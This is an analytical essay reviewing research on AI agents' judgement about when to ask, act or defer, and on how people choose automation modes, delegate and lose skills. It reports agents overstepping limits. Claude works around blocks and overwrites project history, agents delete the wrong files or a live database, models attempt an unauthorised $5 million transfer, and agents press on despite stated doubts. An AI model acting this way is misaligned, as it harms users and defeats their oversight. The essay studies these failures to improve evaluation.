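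In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, auto mode detected the danger but misjudged what the user had consented to. For example, a user asked Claude to "clean up" a proposed code change, and auto mode took this as permission to overwrite the project's history. The traveller's assistant would make the same mistake if it treated "get me home tonight" as approval for any fare.

The 17% is rough because it represents only about nine of the 52 cases, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The cases also came from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so they leave out any overreach that nobody noticed.

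Because most actions are harmless, even a 0.4% error rate can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose one action in 1,000 goes too far. Out of 100,000 actions, auto mode would correctly block about 83 and let 17 through. It would also block about 400 harmless ones. If each block became a question for the user, five questions in six would be unnecessary.

Auto mode avoids this because Claude normally responds to a block by looking for a safer way to do the job, and the user hears about it only after repeated blocks. This saves interruptions, but an agent that keeps looking for another way may find one that the person would also have refused. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that when Claude took unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal use, it had mostly worked around a restriction instead of stopping. A system that detects a limit well can therefore still fail to recognise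 that the person should now decide.

### How able and busy the person is

None of these benchmarks tests whether an agent can tell that someone is busy. The simulated users in the phone, app and programming tasks answer as soon as the agent asks, and in Huang and colleagues' tests nobody answers at all. An agent that asked its question just as the traveller's meeting began would get the same score as one that asked five minutes earlier.

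Moghaddam and Alipour reviewed 50 works on adaptive collaboration between people and AI, and found that only ten modelled uncertainty about the human. Most of those ten used fixed traits, questionnaires or records of how far people relied on the AI, rather than live estimates of the person's state. Methods for estimating a model's uncertainty about its own predictions were much more developed.

The review covers works chosen for their range of methods, so the true share across the field could differ. It also found that researchers usually test whether sensors measure a person's state accurately, but not whether the measurement leads to better help. A camera might correctly detect that the traveller is frowning, but the assistant would still have to work out whether she wants help with her flight or is frowning for an unrelated reason.

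*Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* tested whether a system can predict when someone wants to change the division of work. It used hand-and-brain chess, in which one partner, the "brain", names a type of piece and the other, the "hand", chooses a move with it. Twenty-one players from a local club each played a full game with an AI partner about as strong as an intermediate club player. Before every move, they chose which role to take. They made more than 1,100 choices and switched roles in about a third of them.

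A webcam tracked the players' gaze, which ranged more widely over the board before a switch. But the average difference was only about a sixth of the ordinary variation between moves. A difference that small can be statistically clear over hundreds of moves and still be of little use for predicting the next one.

The researchers then trained a model to predict switches from gaze, timing, the board position and the player's earlier choices, and tested it on players who weren't in the training data. The model made a prediction for each second a player spent thinking. Its precision–recall score was 0.56, compared with 0.39 for guessing.

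Precision is the share of predicted switches that happen, and recall is the share of actual switches that the model predicts. A model can raise its recall by predicting switches more often, but this usually lowers its precision. The score averages precision over the whole range of recall, so a perfect model would get 1. Random guessing gets 0.39 because 39% of the predictions came from turns that ended in a switch.

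At the threshold the researchers chose, precision was 50% and recall 56%. Out of 100 predictions, about 39 would come from turns that ended in a switch. The model would predict a switch about 43 times and be right about 22 times, while 43 random predictions would be right about 17 times. This might be good enough for a discreet suggestion, but if a system changed roles by itself, about half of its changes would be wrong.

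The gaze data contributed less than the study's abstract implies. A model using only the board position scored 0.51, while one using only gaze and timing scored 0.42, hardly better than guessing. Adding all the other information to the board position raised the score by 0.05, and the study doesn't show how much of that came from gaze. Facial expressions of surprise were no different before a switch.

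Interviews with the players suggest why their behaviour was hard to interpret. Under time pressure, some chose to be the hand because the AI's choice of piece left them fewer moves to consider, but another chose to be the brain because the AI would then move quickly. One player took the hand role just to see whether the AI would notice a piece in danger. A system therefore couldn't work out which role someone wants from how rushed they feel, even if it could measure that perfectly.

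Predicting a person's choice is also different from predicting what would help them. On average, moves lost the equivalent of 0.79 of a pawn after a switch, compared with 0.60 when the role stayed the same. Difficult moments may have caused both the switches and the mistakes, but learning to copy these players would not teach a system to do better than they did.

The study measured when people wanted a different role. A system that defers to people also needs information about how well they perform each role, which the study did not measure.

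### How costly a mistake would be

An assistant should be more careful with a non-refundable ticket than with a refundable one, but current agents may not be. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 69 kinds of routine maintenance task, such as deleting old files or restarting a service. They wrote 32 versions of each task, varying how clearly the instruction stated the action and its target, and whether a mistake would stay contained or affect a shared or live system.

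Agents acted in 65.5% of runs when a mistake would stay contained and 64.0% when it could spread. They were much more sensitive to vague instructions, but not sensitive enough. When the instruction named the target exactly, 68% of their actions were correct and went no further than necessary, compared with 9% when it could have meant several things. In 75% of the actions taken on these ambiguous instructions, the agent changed the wrong thing. Across the five combinations of agent and model, the agent changed the wrong thing or went further than necessary in 56–68% of the runs in which it acted.

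These agents mostly used smaller models, and the researchers had turned off confirmation requests, so a user working with a strong model in a cautious mode should fare better. But Ji and colleagues cite a 2026 incident at the company PocketOS, where an agent reportedly working on a test system deleted the live database and its backups, disrupting the car-rental firms that relied on it.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found much the same in *AgentAbstain*, with stronger models. Their benchmark has 263 pairs of tasks. The agent should carry out one task in each pair. The other differs by a single detail that means the agent should refuse or ask. An agent scores on a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly, so one that always acts or always refuses gets zero. The best of the 17 models scored 59.5%.

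Half of the pairs involved changing something, such as sending an email, and the other half only asked for information. Agents correctly held back in 58.5% of the pairs that involved a change and 61.8% of those that didn't, so they were no more careful when they could do lasting damage. In one task, three models tried to transfer $5 million without proper authorisation, and failed only because the simulated account didn't have enough money.

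Another task asked the agent to cancel a flight and book a new one, but the instructions for the new booking contradicted each other. Seven models pointed out the contradiction only after cancelling the flight, when it was too late to keep the original seat. An assistant that understood the consequences of each step would have looked for a replacement first.

This is the easiest of the five judgements to replace with a fixed rule, such as requiring approval for payments, deletions and messages. Such a rule covers many serious mistakes, but not ones whose harm depends on the person, such as missing a child's birthday.

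### How likely the system is to be wrong

An agent that doesn't realise it could be mistaken may have no reason to ask. Liu and colleagues found that agents were best at recognising that they lacked the tools for a job, scoring 67% on those pairs, but scored only 28% when two sources of information conflicted. Missing tools or a missing goal stop the work, whereas an agent with conflicting sources can pick one and carry on, which may be why agents overlook conflicts so often.

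An agent may notice a problem and still not stop. In some of Liu and colleagues' tasks, a reason to stop emerged only during the work. In 74% of the failures on these tasks, the reason had appeared in a tool's output, but the agent carried on. Trinh and colleagues saw something similar in Claude Opus 4.6. In 45% of one class of failures, the model acknowledged in its written reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway. In these cases, a rule that forces the agent to stop once it has expressed serious doubt would help more than a better estimate of uncertainty.

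Models' stated confidence isn't a reliable guide either. Moghaddam and Alipour cite research showing that language models rarely express doubt unless asked, and that they are usually overconfident when they are asked. In experiments, people relied more on answers that sounded sure and made more mistakes as a result.

Better performance on ordinary tasks won't necessarily solve this. The agents in *AgentAbstain* carried out 80.6% of the tasks they should have acted on, but held back on only 59.1% of those they should have left alone. The tasks came in pairs, one of each kind, and a model that could do the first was no more likely to hold back on the second. Newer GPT-5 and DeepSeek models were better than their predecessors at acting but worse at holding back. Newer Claude and Gemini models held back correctly more often than their predecessors, by 13 and 22 percentage points respectively,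 so developers can evidently improve this judgement.

### Better tests

The evidence supports trusting an assistant with some judgements more than others. It can often infer a stable habit from a good record, follow a stated limit, and recognise that it lacks a tool. It is much less reliable at noticing an unstated limit, judging how much damage a mistake could do, or reading a person's state from their behaviour. Better tests could show whether newer systems have overcome these weaknesses.

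Varying the person as well as the request would improve these tests. A test could give an agent the same cancelled flight several times, with the traveller at the gate, in a meeting, or asleep, and check whether the agent changes when and how it asks questions. Liu and colleagues' method of changing one detail at a time would suit this well. The test should also include some users who reply late, don't know the answer, or approve everything, since real people do all of these things.

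Before an agent acts, researchers could also ask it for the probability that the traveller wants a ticket. If it answers 95% in each of 200 cases, she should want the ticket in about 190 of them. This would distinguish an agent that misjudges what people want from one that estimates it well but acts too readily on its estimates.

Scores should also reflect how much harm each mistake does. Trinh and colleagues combine the share of necessary questions that an agent asks with the share of its questions that are relevant. They use the harmonic mean, an average that is low if either share is low, so an agent that asks 50 questions to resolve four of five obstacles scores 14.5%. This discourages needless questions, but it can favour the wrong agent because it ignores how harmful each mistake is.

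In an example with 100 possible bookings, the traveller doesn't want 20 of them. A quiet assistant asks about 10 of the unwanted bookings and none of the wanted ones. A cautious assistant asks about 19 of the unwanted bookings and 40 of the wanted ones. As before, each question counts as a loss of 0.2, and each unwanted ticket counts as a loss of 3 if it is non-refundable but only 0.2 if it is refundable.

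| | Quiet assistant | Cautious assistant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Necessary questions asked | 50% | 95% |
| Questions that were relevant | 100% | 32% |
| Combined score | **67%** | 48% |
| Total cost, non-refundable tickets | 32.0 | **14.8** |
| Total cost, refundable tickets | **4.0** | 12.0 |

The quiet assistant gets the better combined score in both cases, but with non-refundable tickets it costs the traveller more than twice as much. A test based on her costs would rank a different assistant first for each kind of ticket. It would also give credit to an assistant that could tell which kind of ticket she had and change how often it asked.

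## Whether people choose the right mode for themselves

A system that lets people choose the mode doesn't have to assess them, but it relies on them to judge their own abilities and attention accurately. The Denver traveller knows better than anyone whether she wants to be home tonight, but she may not know whether she would find a better fare than her assistant, or whether she will still read its requests carefully after the fortieth. Several experiments have measured how well people make such judgements.

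### Knowing what one knows

Delegating well takes metaknowledge, which is knowledge of one's own competence. A person who has it can simply do a task herself when she is sure of the answer and hand it over otherwise. Handing over a task she would have got wrong can't make the result worse, even if the AI is bad at it.

*Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration* (Fügener, Grahl and colleagues, 2019; journal version 2022) tested how well people delegate. Participants labelled 100 photographs of animals and everyday objects, choosing from ten options for each and earning five cents per correct answer. One group could pass any photograph to an image-recognition AI whose overall accuracy they knew, and they still earned five cents if the AI was right. The researchers also tested delegation in the other direction by having the AI hand a photograph to a person whenever its confidence was below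 71.7%, the average accuracy of people working alone.

| Who labelled the pictures | Correct |
| --- | --- |
| People alone | 71.7% |
| The AI alone | 77.0% |
| People who could delegate to the AI | 74.0% |
| The AI, when it could delegate to people | 87.0% |
| A perfect division of the pictures between them | 89.9% |

The option to delegate raised people's accuracy by only about two percentage points, which could be chance, and they still did worse than the AI alone. They delegated sensibly among the easier pictures, handing the AI more of those that other people often got wrong. Among the 41 hardest pictures, difficulty made no difference to how often they delegated.

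People might have delegated badly because they didn't know the rule or didn't want to use the AI. A second experiment tested both explanations with 453 new participants, who rated their certainty about each picture from 1 to 4. The researchers advised one group to keep only the pictures they rated 4. For another group, the software applied that rule automatically. Both groups delegated about 34% of the pictures, compared with 13% in a group without advice, so people were willing to use the AI. But accuracy rose only from 74.8% to 76.7% with advice and 77.5% with the automatic rule. Delegating all 100 pictures would have given 77%. Fügener and colleagues conclude that the participants lacked metaknowledge, because they couldn't tell which of the difficult pictures they would get wrong.

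The participants' ratings still reflected their accuracy. In the group without advice, people were right about 87% of the pictures they kept and rated 4, and 43% of those they kept and rated 1. If people had labelled two-thirds of the pictures with 87% accuracy and passed the rest to an AI with 77% accuracy, the combined accuracy would have been about 84%. The group with the automatic rule fell well short of that. Fügener and colleagues suspect that some people in this group claimed to be certain so that they could keep a picture. The AI may also have done worse than usual on the pictures it received, since a cluttered photograph can be hard for both people and AI. Poor metaknowledge may therefore explain only part of the shortfall.

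Feedback didn't help. In a later experiment, 141 people saw the correct answer and the AI's answer after every picture. They delegated 12.4% of the pictures and scored 54.4%, against 12.0% and 53.4% for a group that got no feedback. (Both groups did much worse than the earlier participants, as others have found with online workers during the pandemic.)

The AI delegated well because it had the metaknowledge that people lacked. On average it gave its answers a 76.9% chance of being right, and 77 of the 100 were right. Letting the AI delegate still helped when the researchers blurred the pictures, which cut its own accuracy to 54%. With a suitable threshold, the AI and the people together scored about 63%. A chatbot that is usually overconfident might gain much less from the same rule.

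### When people delegate better

Moghaddam and Alipour write that people "systematically" lack the metaknowledge to delegate well, but they cite a single study for this. Later experiments suggest that how well people delegate depends on what they know about the AI and on what they have to decide.

In *Knowing (not) to know*, experts made a series of predictions and could delegate any of them to an AI. Experts who first saw explanations of how the AI reached its predictions had confidence that more closely matched their performance, and they delegated more often and with better results. The explanations helped only if they showed that the AI's reasoning differed from the expert's. Perhaps seeing another method helps people notice the limits of their own.

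*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied delegation in quiz tournaments. Nine teams of experienced players chose AI teammates whose accuracy ranged from about 30% to 80%. On some questions, any player or AI could buzz in, and a wrong answer shut the whole team out of the question. Teams could mute an AI between questions, which stopped it from buzzing for the rest of the game.

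Eight of the nine teams scored more by muting their AI teammates than they would have by leaving them on. They captured 79% of the gain possible for someone who knew in advance how each AI would perform. But they tended to act late, with 73% of their mutes coming after the best moment, when the AI might already have lost them points.

Muting an AI is closer to choosing a mode than handing a single picture to one is. A quiz team only had to judge whether an AI was helping overall, which it could do by watching the AI, while the people labelling photographs had to work out which ones they would get wrong themselves. The quiz players were also experts with teammates to consult, so the type of decision may not fully explain the difference. Still, the contrast gives some support to having people set a mode for a stretch of work instead of deciding item by item.

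### Misjudging what the AI saves

People who know their own abilities well can still delegate badly because they are wrong about the AI. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, ran three studies with 2,691 people on short tasks such as adding 27 and 56 or naming an Olympic medallist. One group predicted whether they would use a chatbot for each task, while another did the tasks with a chatbot available. The first group predicted they would use it for 33% of tasks, but the second used it for 47%. On the easier tasks, predicted use was 20% and actual use was 38%.

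People also expected the chatbot to save them far more time than it did:

| | Predicted time | Actual time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Without the chatbot | 99 seconds | 94 seconds |
| With the chatbot | 43 seconds | 86 seconds |

Participants predicted roughly how long they would take on their own, but took twice as long as they expected with the chatbot. On the easier tasks, using it slowed them down by ten seconds on average. Writing the prompt took longer than reading the reply, even though participants copied and pasted 41% of prompts from the instructions.

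Using the chatbot also made people more likely to choose it again. In the third study, the researchers assigned people to do two tasks either with the chatbot or by themselves, then let them choose how to do two easy ones. Those who had used the chatbot chose it 44.5% of the time, compared with 27.7% for the others, and were less likely to think the tasks would be quicker to do alone. If modes work the same way, people will tend to stay in whichever one they start in, even if it doesn't suit the next task.

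People may still have had good reasons to use the chatbot, such as avoiding a mistake or checking an answer, and a few wasted seconds hardly matter. Overestimating the time saved would matter more on longer jobs, where AI can save much more time but a bad decision to delegate also wastes more.

People can also misjudge their finished work. PsyPost's *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence* describes a study in which strong and weak performers who used AI overestimated their test scores by similar amounts. The AI alone scored higher than the people using it, who sometimes accepted its bad advice or overruled its good advice.

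### Granting permission once and for all

An agent often needs personal data to do its job, and asking the user for each item would be tiresome, so many systems let the user grant a standing permission. Granting it is a choice of mode, because it determines what the agent may do without asking.

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked roughly 200 Americans to train an imaginary personal assistant. Each answered 20 questions about sharing data with tools such as a travel-booking service or a calendar. They could always share the data, share it this time, refuse this time, or never share it. In five of the questions, the assistant asked for something the task didn't require, and participants were warned that this might happen.

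None of the participants handled every request correctly. About 97% shared unneeded data at least once, and 90% did so in at least 15% of the requests they saw. Help Net Security's *How researchers are teaching AI agents to ask for permission* understates this, reporting that about 90% shared unneeded information in at least some scenarios. It also reports that about 95% granted automatic sharing at least once, but this figure is uncertain because the paper it covers gives both 95.1% and 82.8% for what appears to be the same thing.

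Participants also said which data they thought a task needed, which helps explain the over-sharing. They shared unneeded data about 78% of the time when they thought the task needed it, and about 38% of the time when they knew it didn't. Better information might therefore prevent much of the over-sharing, but not all of it.

Much of this was probably harmless. People were most careless with information such as the name of an online workspace, which they shared unnecessarily in 89% of cases. They were far more careful with US Social Security numbers, which they withheld 46% of the time even when the task required one. They chose "always share" for 56% of entertainment data but only 22% of financial data. The traveller might sensibly let her assistant see her calendar at any time and still want it to ask before sending anyone her passport.

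Participants seem to have noticed some of the assistant's mistakes. The percentage who chose "never share" at least once rose from 68% to 79% when the assistant asked for unneeded data. The percentage who chose "always share" at least once fell from 83% to 74%, but this is weaker evidence because only five of the 20 questions included unneeded data, so people had fewer chances to choose that option.

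The study may understate how freely people share, because it began with privacy questions that made participants more cautious. But participants also had no real data to lose, which may have made them share more freely.

Wu and colleagues suggest leaving most of these decisions to a model that predicts what each user would choose. Their model matched 85% of participants' decisions, and 94% when limited to confident predictions. This would spare people a lot of questions, though a model could score well by reproducing the participants' mistakes.

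### More freedom and more interruptions

People might choose better after months of using the same system. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides evidence from millions of interactions with its models, including those in Claude Code. Among users with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20% of sessions ran with full auto-approval, so that Claude never had to wait for permission. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted Claude more. Those with around ten sessions did so in 5% of turns, compared with around 9% for more experienced users. (A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks something or the user stops it.)

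The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. The growth was steady and didn't jump when new models came out, so Anthropic thinks it partly reflects users' growing trust and ambition. Among Anthropic's own employees, the number of times a person had to step in fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

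Anthropic thinks people learn a better way to supervise. Beginners check every action beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let Claude work, watch it, and step in when something goes wrong. This would be a good use of their attention, since most actions are harmless.

The same figures are compatible with growing complacency. An interruption rate depends on how often Claude goes wrong as well as on how often the user catches it, and people may give Claude harder tasks as they gain experience. The following numbers are invented, and assume that users interrupt only to correct mistakes:

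| | Turns that go wrong | Share the user catches | Interruptions | Mistakes missed per 100 turns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beginner | 10% | 50% | 5% | 5 |
| Expert who supervises well | 10% | 90% | 9% | 1 |
| Complacent expert with harder tasks | 30% | 30% | 9% | 21 |

Both experts interrupt in 9% of turns, but one misses 21 times as many mistakes as the other. Anthropic can count interruptions, but its usage data doesn't show how many mistakes a user missed or whether they were watching the screen.

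People also interrupt Claude for reasons other than catching a mistake. In about a third of cases, they interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to carry on alone. An experienced user who interrupts more often may just be less patient.

The rise in auto-approval is ambiguous too. Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, so some users may have taken a while to change a setting they never liked. The most experienced users were also unusually heavy users. The figures cover accounts opened after 19 September 2025, and the study came out five months later, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions was averaging about five a day. People who trusted Claude from the start may have been more likely to use it that much.

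Anthropic acknowledges most of these explanations, and notes that software is unusually easy to supervise because people can test it before releasing it. The Decoder interprets the same results less favourably, saying that experienced users give the AI more freedom but don't intervene much more often.

Claude also limits its own autonomy by asking questions. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. It stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and only 11% of stops were to get approval or confirmation before acting. If Claude stops at the right moments, a user can reasonably leave it alone in between. But the number of questions doesn't show whether they were necessary or well timed. A user who has learned to expect a question before anything important happens may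 also not be watching when Claude fails to ask one.

Data on other companies' use of Anthropic's models is just as hard to interpret. A person was involved in some way in 87% of the actions that agents took on the simplest tasks, but only 67% on complex ones. This could mean that people supervise least where the most can go wrong, or that nobody can approve every step of a job with hundreds of steps. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026) points out that longer runs give people fewer chances to step in, so more depends on their first instructions and their final check.

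### Planting a dangerous command

A direct way to tell good supervision from complacency is to plant a mistake and see who notices. Anthropic later tested manual approval this way, as part of its case for making auto mode the default. It hired 1,053 testers through a research company to work on coding tasks with Claude Code. Once in each session, the software replaced an ordinary permission request with one for an obviously dangerous command, which would never run.

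The testers refused the commands 13.6% of the time. They refused about 17% of those early in a session but only about 5% of those after 50 or more requests, which is consistent with approval fatigue. The model that checks actions in auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

If ordinary users are like the testers, those who stop approving each action give up very little protection. That supports Anthropic's view that regulators shouldn't require a person to approve every step. The testers may have been less careful than people working on their own projects, though, since they had nothing of their own to lose. The experiment also didn't measure how well experienced users watch an agent they have left to run. To measure this, the researchers would have to plant a mistake in the middle of an auto-approved session and see whether the user interrupts.

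Users' settings suggest that some have handed over more control than they realise. Anthropic found in June 2026 that about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules letting certain commands run without approval. Many of these rules let Claude Code run any program in a language such as Python. Because a Python program can delete files or send data elsewhere, such a rule is nearly the same in practice as allowing every command, though it sounds narrower.

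### When convenience costs a skill

A mode that suits today's task can still leave a person worse at the next one. In *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) tested this with nearly a thousand high-school students in maths classes. Some practised with a version of GPT-4 that worked like an ordinary chatbot, others used a version designed to give hints instead of answers, and a control group had no AI.

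Students with the ordinary chatbot did 48% better than the control group on practice problems, but 17% worse on a later exam taken without it. A version with safeguards largely prevented this harm. The researchers think students used the ordinary chatbot as a "crutch", getting through the exercises without learning how to do them.

*Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) notes that students who practised with unrestricted access to a language model did not recognise that they did worse afterwards, so their own judgement would not have protected them. *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (2026) gives a likely reason, that people mistake ease for understanding. It warns that students may give high ratings to features that stop them from learning, such as immediate answers. A company that used those ratings to decide how to change its tutor could make it less useful even as it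 became more popular.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 mostly junior programmers learn an unfamiliar software library, and gave half of them an AI assistant. Those with the assistant weren't significantly faster, and they averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for the others. People who asked the assistant to explain things tended to score better than those who had it write all the code. But participants chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for explanations may have been more interested in learning.

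AI can also build a skill if the person does the work and the AI comments on it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a trial in which 968 people practised communicating with empathy while an AI assessed and guided them. They improved by 0.98 standard deviations on most measures, enough to lift an average person above about five in six of the others. According to the same paper, though, trials like these assign people an interface but don't control how they think while using it. A student with the hint-giving tutor can still ignore the hints, and one with an ordinary chatbot can use it to check finished work.

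The evidence from schools is thin. Stanford's November 2026 review, AI Hub for Education's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), by Walker, Fesler and colleagues, drew on a collection of 1,686 papers and found 52 studies that could show cause and effect, up from 20 in its March edition. Education Week's *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* (2026) reports the review's finding that students generally learned more when AI explained things or gave them practice than when it did the work for them. Neither use helped consistently, so a mode that explains is more likely to help students learn but can't be relied on to do so.

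It is also unclear how long the effects last. Only 11 of the 50 works that Moghaddam and Alipour reviewed followed people beyond a single episode. In *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026) looked at students' ordinary study habits instead of a brief experiment, and found that generative AI reduced both the time students spent on maths problems and what they learned from them.

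### Teaching someone who asked for an answer

Suppose a trainee clerk at an airline asks an AI system whether a passenger who missed a connection is owed compensation. The system can give her the answer in one minute or teach her the rule in six. Once she knows the rule, she can settle a similar claim in half a minute without asking. The lesson takes five minutes longer than the answer and saves half a minute on each later claim, so she makes up the time after ten claims. If she will handle hundreds, she is better off with the lesson, even though she asked for the answer, but if she is only covering for a colleague this afternoon, she is better off with the answer.

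One can argue that the system should sometimes favour teaching because the clerk is badly placed to make this choice. With a queue in front of her, she feels the five minutes immediately, but she probably won't notice a skill she never acquired. The system also can't avoid influencing her, because the designer has to pick a default mode, and Yu and colleagues' results suggest that she may well stay in it. That default might as well be one that helps her learn.

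The objection is that this is paternalistic. The clerk is an adult who has said what she wants, and a system that makes her sit through a lesson overrides her judgment of her own interests. It could easily be wrong, since she may already know the rule and just want to check it, or be leaving the job next month. Most of the evidence of harm comes from people who were supposed to be learning something, so it doesn't show that everyone should learn everything they ask about. The Denver traveller would be right to resent a lesson on fare classes while the last seat was selling.

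A person might also care about things other than skill. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) asks people whether they worry that automating an activity would make it less valuable or fulfilling to them. Someone may want to plan her own holidays because she enjoys it, or hand the job over because she doesn't, and a system that considered only her skills would misunderstand either decision.

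One way to address the charge of paternalism is to ask the clerk which she wants. "Shall I just give you the answer, or would you like to be able to do these yourself?" takes a few seconds to read and leaves the decision with her. But with passengers waiting, she will probably choose the answer every time, and if the question appears with every claim, she will soon stop reading it. It would be better to ask once, when she starts the job, and to keep a button she can use to skip the lesson when she is in a hurry.

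The experiments give good reason to doubt that people know which way of working will teach them most, but much less reason to doubt that they know whether they want to learn. The system could therefore ask the clerk about her aim and then choose for her between hints, explanations and practice. If she has said that she wants to learn but later demands a complete answer, the system could remind her of what she said and then give her the answer.

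A milder option is to show people how they use the AI and let them decide whether to change. *Designing Against Deskilling* tested giving learners feedback on their own AI use and found that it reduced how much of their thinking they handed to the assistant. The clerk's software might show her at the end of the week that she had asked about the same rule 14 times. She could then decide to learn the rule or keep looking it up.

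The charge of paternalism is weaker when a person's loss of skill would harm someone else. A hospital may want its doctors to read some scans unaided, because patients depend on the doctors' ability to notice when the AI is wrong. But the hospital should make that decision itself, so that a doctor who would rather let the AI read every scan knows who made the rule and can argue with them.

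## Whether changing mode improves results, and what each change costs

Changing mode is worthwhile only if the improvement in results outweighs the drawbacks of switching. The possible improvement depends on how well a person and an AI system perform together compared with either alone, and on average their combined performance is disappointing.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the meta-analysis that Afroogh and colleagues cite, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. It reports differences in Hedges' g, which is roughly the number of standard deviations between two averages. People with AI scored 0.64 higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than the better of the two working alone (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). If results follow a bell curve, an average combined result beats about 41% of the results that the better party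 gets alone.

| Results included | Combination compared with the better party alone |
| --- | --- |
| All | −0.23 |
| Decision tasks | −0.27 |
| Creation tasks | +0.19 |
| Tasks where the person was better alone | +0.46 |
| Tasks where the AI was better alone | −0.54 |

In a decision task, people choose from fixed options, and in a creation task they produce something open-ended, such as a text or an image. The gain on creation tasks comes from only 34 results and could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task is statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that creation tasks involve a lot of routine filling-in that AI can do. But in most of the decision experiments, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person usually made the final choice.

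One of the experiments shows how much a change of mode might gain. Asked to spot fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with the AI's advice 69%. For photographs of birds, the figures were 73%, 81% and 90%. Suppose a job consists of 100 reviews and 100 birds:

| Arrangement | Correct answers out of 200 |
| --- | --- |
| Person alone throughout | 136 |
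| AI alone throughout | 146 |
| Person with the AI's advice throughout | 159 |
| AI alone for the reviews, person with advice for the birds | **163** |

Changing mode between the reviews and the birds produces four more correct answers than the best fixed arrangement. If the change distracted the person enough to misjudge five more birds, the fixed arrangement would produce better results.

Newer systems don't seem to have removed the shortfall. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, with 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53. In the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.35. This doesn't show that the shortfall has grown, because the confidence intervals of the two analyses overlap and the newer estimate falls to 0.20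 when outliers are removed. The analysis also covers only peer-reviewed papers, which lag behind the best current models. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked a sample of 30 papers at each stage.

In the newer analysis, combinations did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. This gives some support to dividing work, but experiments that divide it may also differ in other ways, and the researchers tested many factors without correcting for the number of comparisons. In the 2024 analysis, only three experiments had assigned separate parts in advance, and their average gain of 0.22 could easily be due to chance.

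### Changeable automation against fixed automation

Those experiments mostly kept people in one mode. Johnson (2025), in *Teaming With Technology*, pooled 35 studies that compared fixed automation or manual work with automation whose level could change during use. Changeable automation improved task performance by about 0.35 standard deviations and safety measures, such as noticing critical events and recovering from failures, by about 0.30. It reduced workload by about 0.50.

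We can't tell from these averages whether the system or the user should change the level, because Johnson combined systems of both kinds. The averages also don't isolate the benefit of changing level. Some comparison groups did the work by hand, so part of the gain may come from having any automation at all.

The numbers are also hard to check. Johnson is the sole author of this conference paper, and its estimates are rounded. All three confidence intervals extend exactly 0.25 either side of the average, which would be very unlikely if the figures were precise. The reference list has only 22 entries, several of them theoretical, so a reader can't tell which 35 studies went into the averages.

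Johnson also compares triggers but doesn't give separate figures for them. Triggers based on the person's state, such as high workload, produced the largest gains. Triggers based on events came next, and those based on a drop in performance had the smallest and least consistent effects. Operators may resent software that takes over the moment they slip, especially if they could have recovered on their own. The advantage of state-based triggers may not carry over to an assistant that has to guess how busy someone is from her calendar.

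About half of the studies found that people worked faster or more accurately when the level of automation could change. In the studies that found no difference, the workload was often low or the fixed automation already worked well. Johnson concludes that changing the level helps most when demands vary unpredictably.

### Experiments on who makes the change

A better way to find out who should change the mode is to give people the same task and vary only who makes the change. Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues came close to this in two experiments with students, reported in *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*. Each student had to simultaneously keep a moving target on track, watch for failures in an automated system, and keep two tanks at the right level.

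In the first experiment, a computer estimated students' engagement from their brain waves and used the estimate to switch the tracking task between manual and automatic. In the second, students pressed the space bar whenever they wanted ten seconds of automatic tracking. In both experiments, each student in a comparison group got the same schedule of changes as a student in the main group but had no influence over it.

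Students who chose the changes themselves made 43% larger errors with the tanks than students who got the same schedule without choosing, and they rated their workload at 73 rather than 61. Getting help when they wanted it should have helped the choosers, if anything, but deciding when to ask for it was apparently a fourth task on top of the other three.

The brain-wave system did no better than its own comparison group on any performance measure. Bailey and colleagues found that workload was 20% lower with it than with the space-bar system, but performance was not significantly different. The abstract of their published paper (2006) adds that students using the brain-wave system were more aware of the gauge settings. The experiments give good evidence that choosing a mode takes effort, but much weaker evidence that a system chooses better than a person.

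They also tested an unusually demanding form of user control, in which the automation switched itself off after ten seconds and anyone who wanted more had to keep asking for it. By contrast, a traveller who sets her assistant's mode before a two-hour meeting only has to decide once.

Letting users change the level of automation themselves worked slightly better than changing it automatically in a 2012 experiment by Sauer and colleagues, which Johnson cites. People ran a simulated industrial process, sometimes under the stress of loud noise. For some, the automation changed level after certain events, for others it changed when their performance dropped, and the rest changed it themselves. None of the three methods clearly led to better performance than the others. People who changed the level themselves managed the process more actively and felt more confident, while those whose automation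 responded to their performance reported more workload, fatigue and anxiety.

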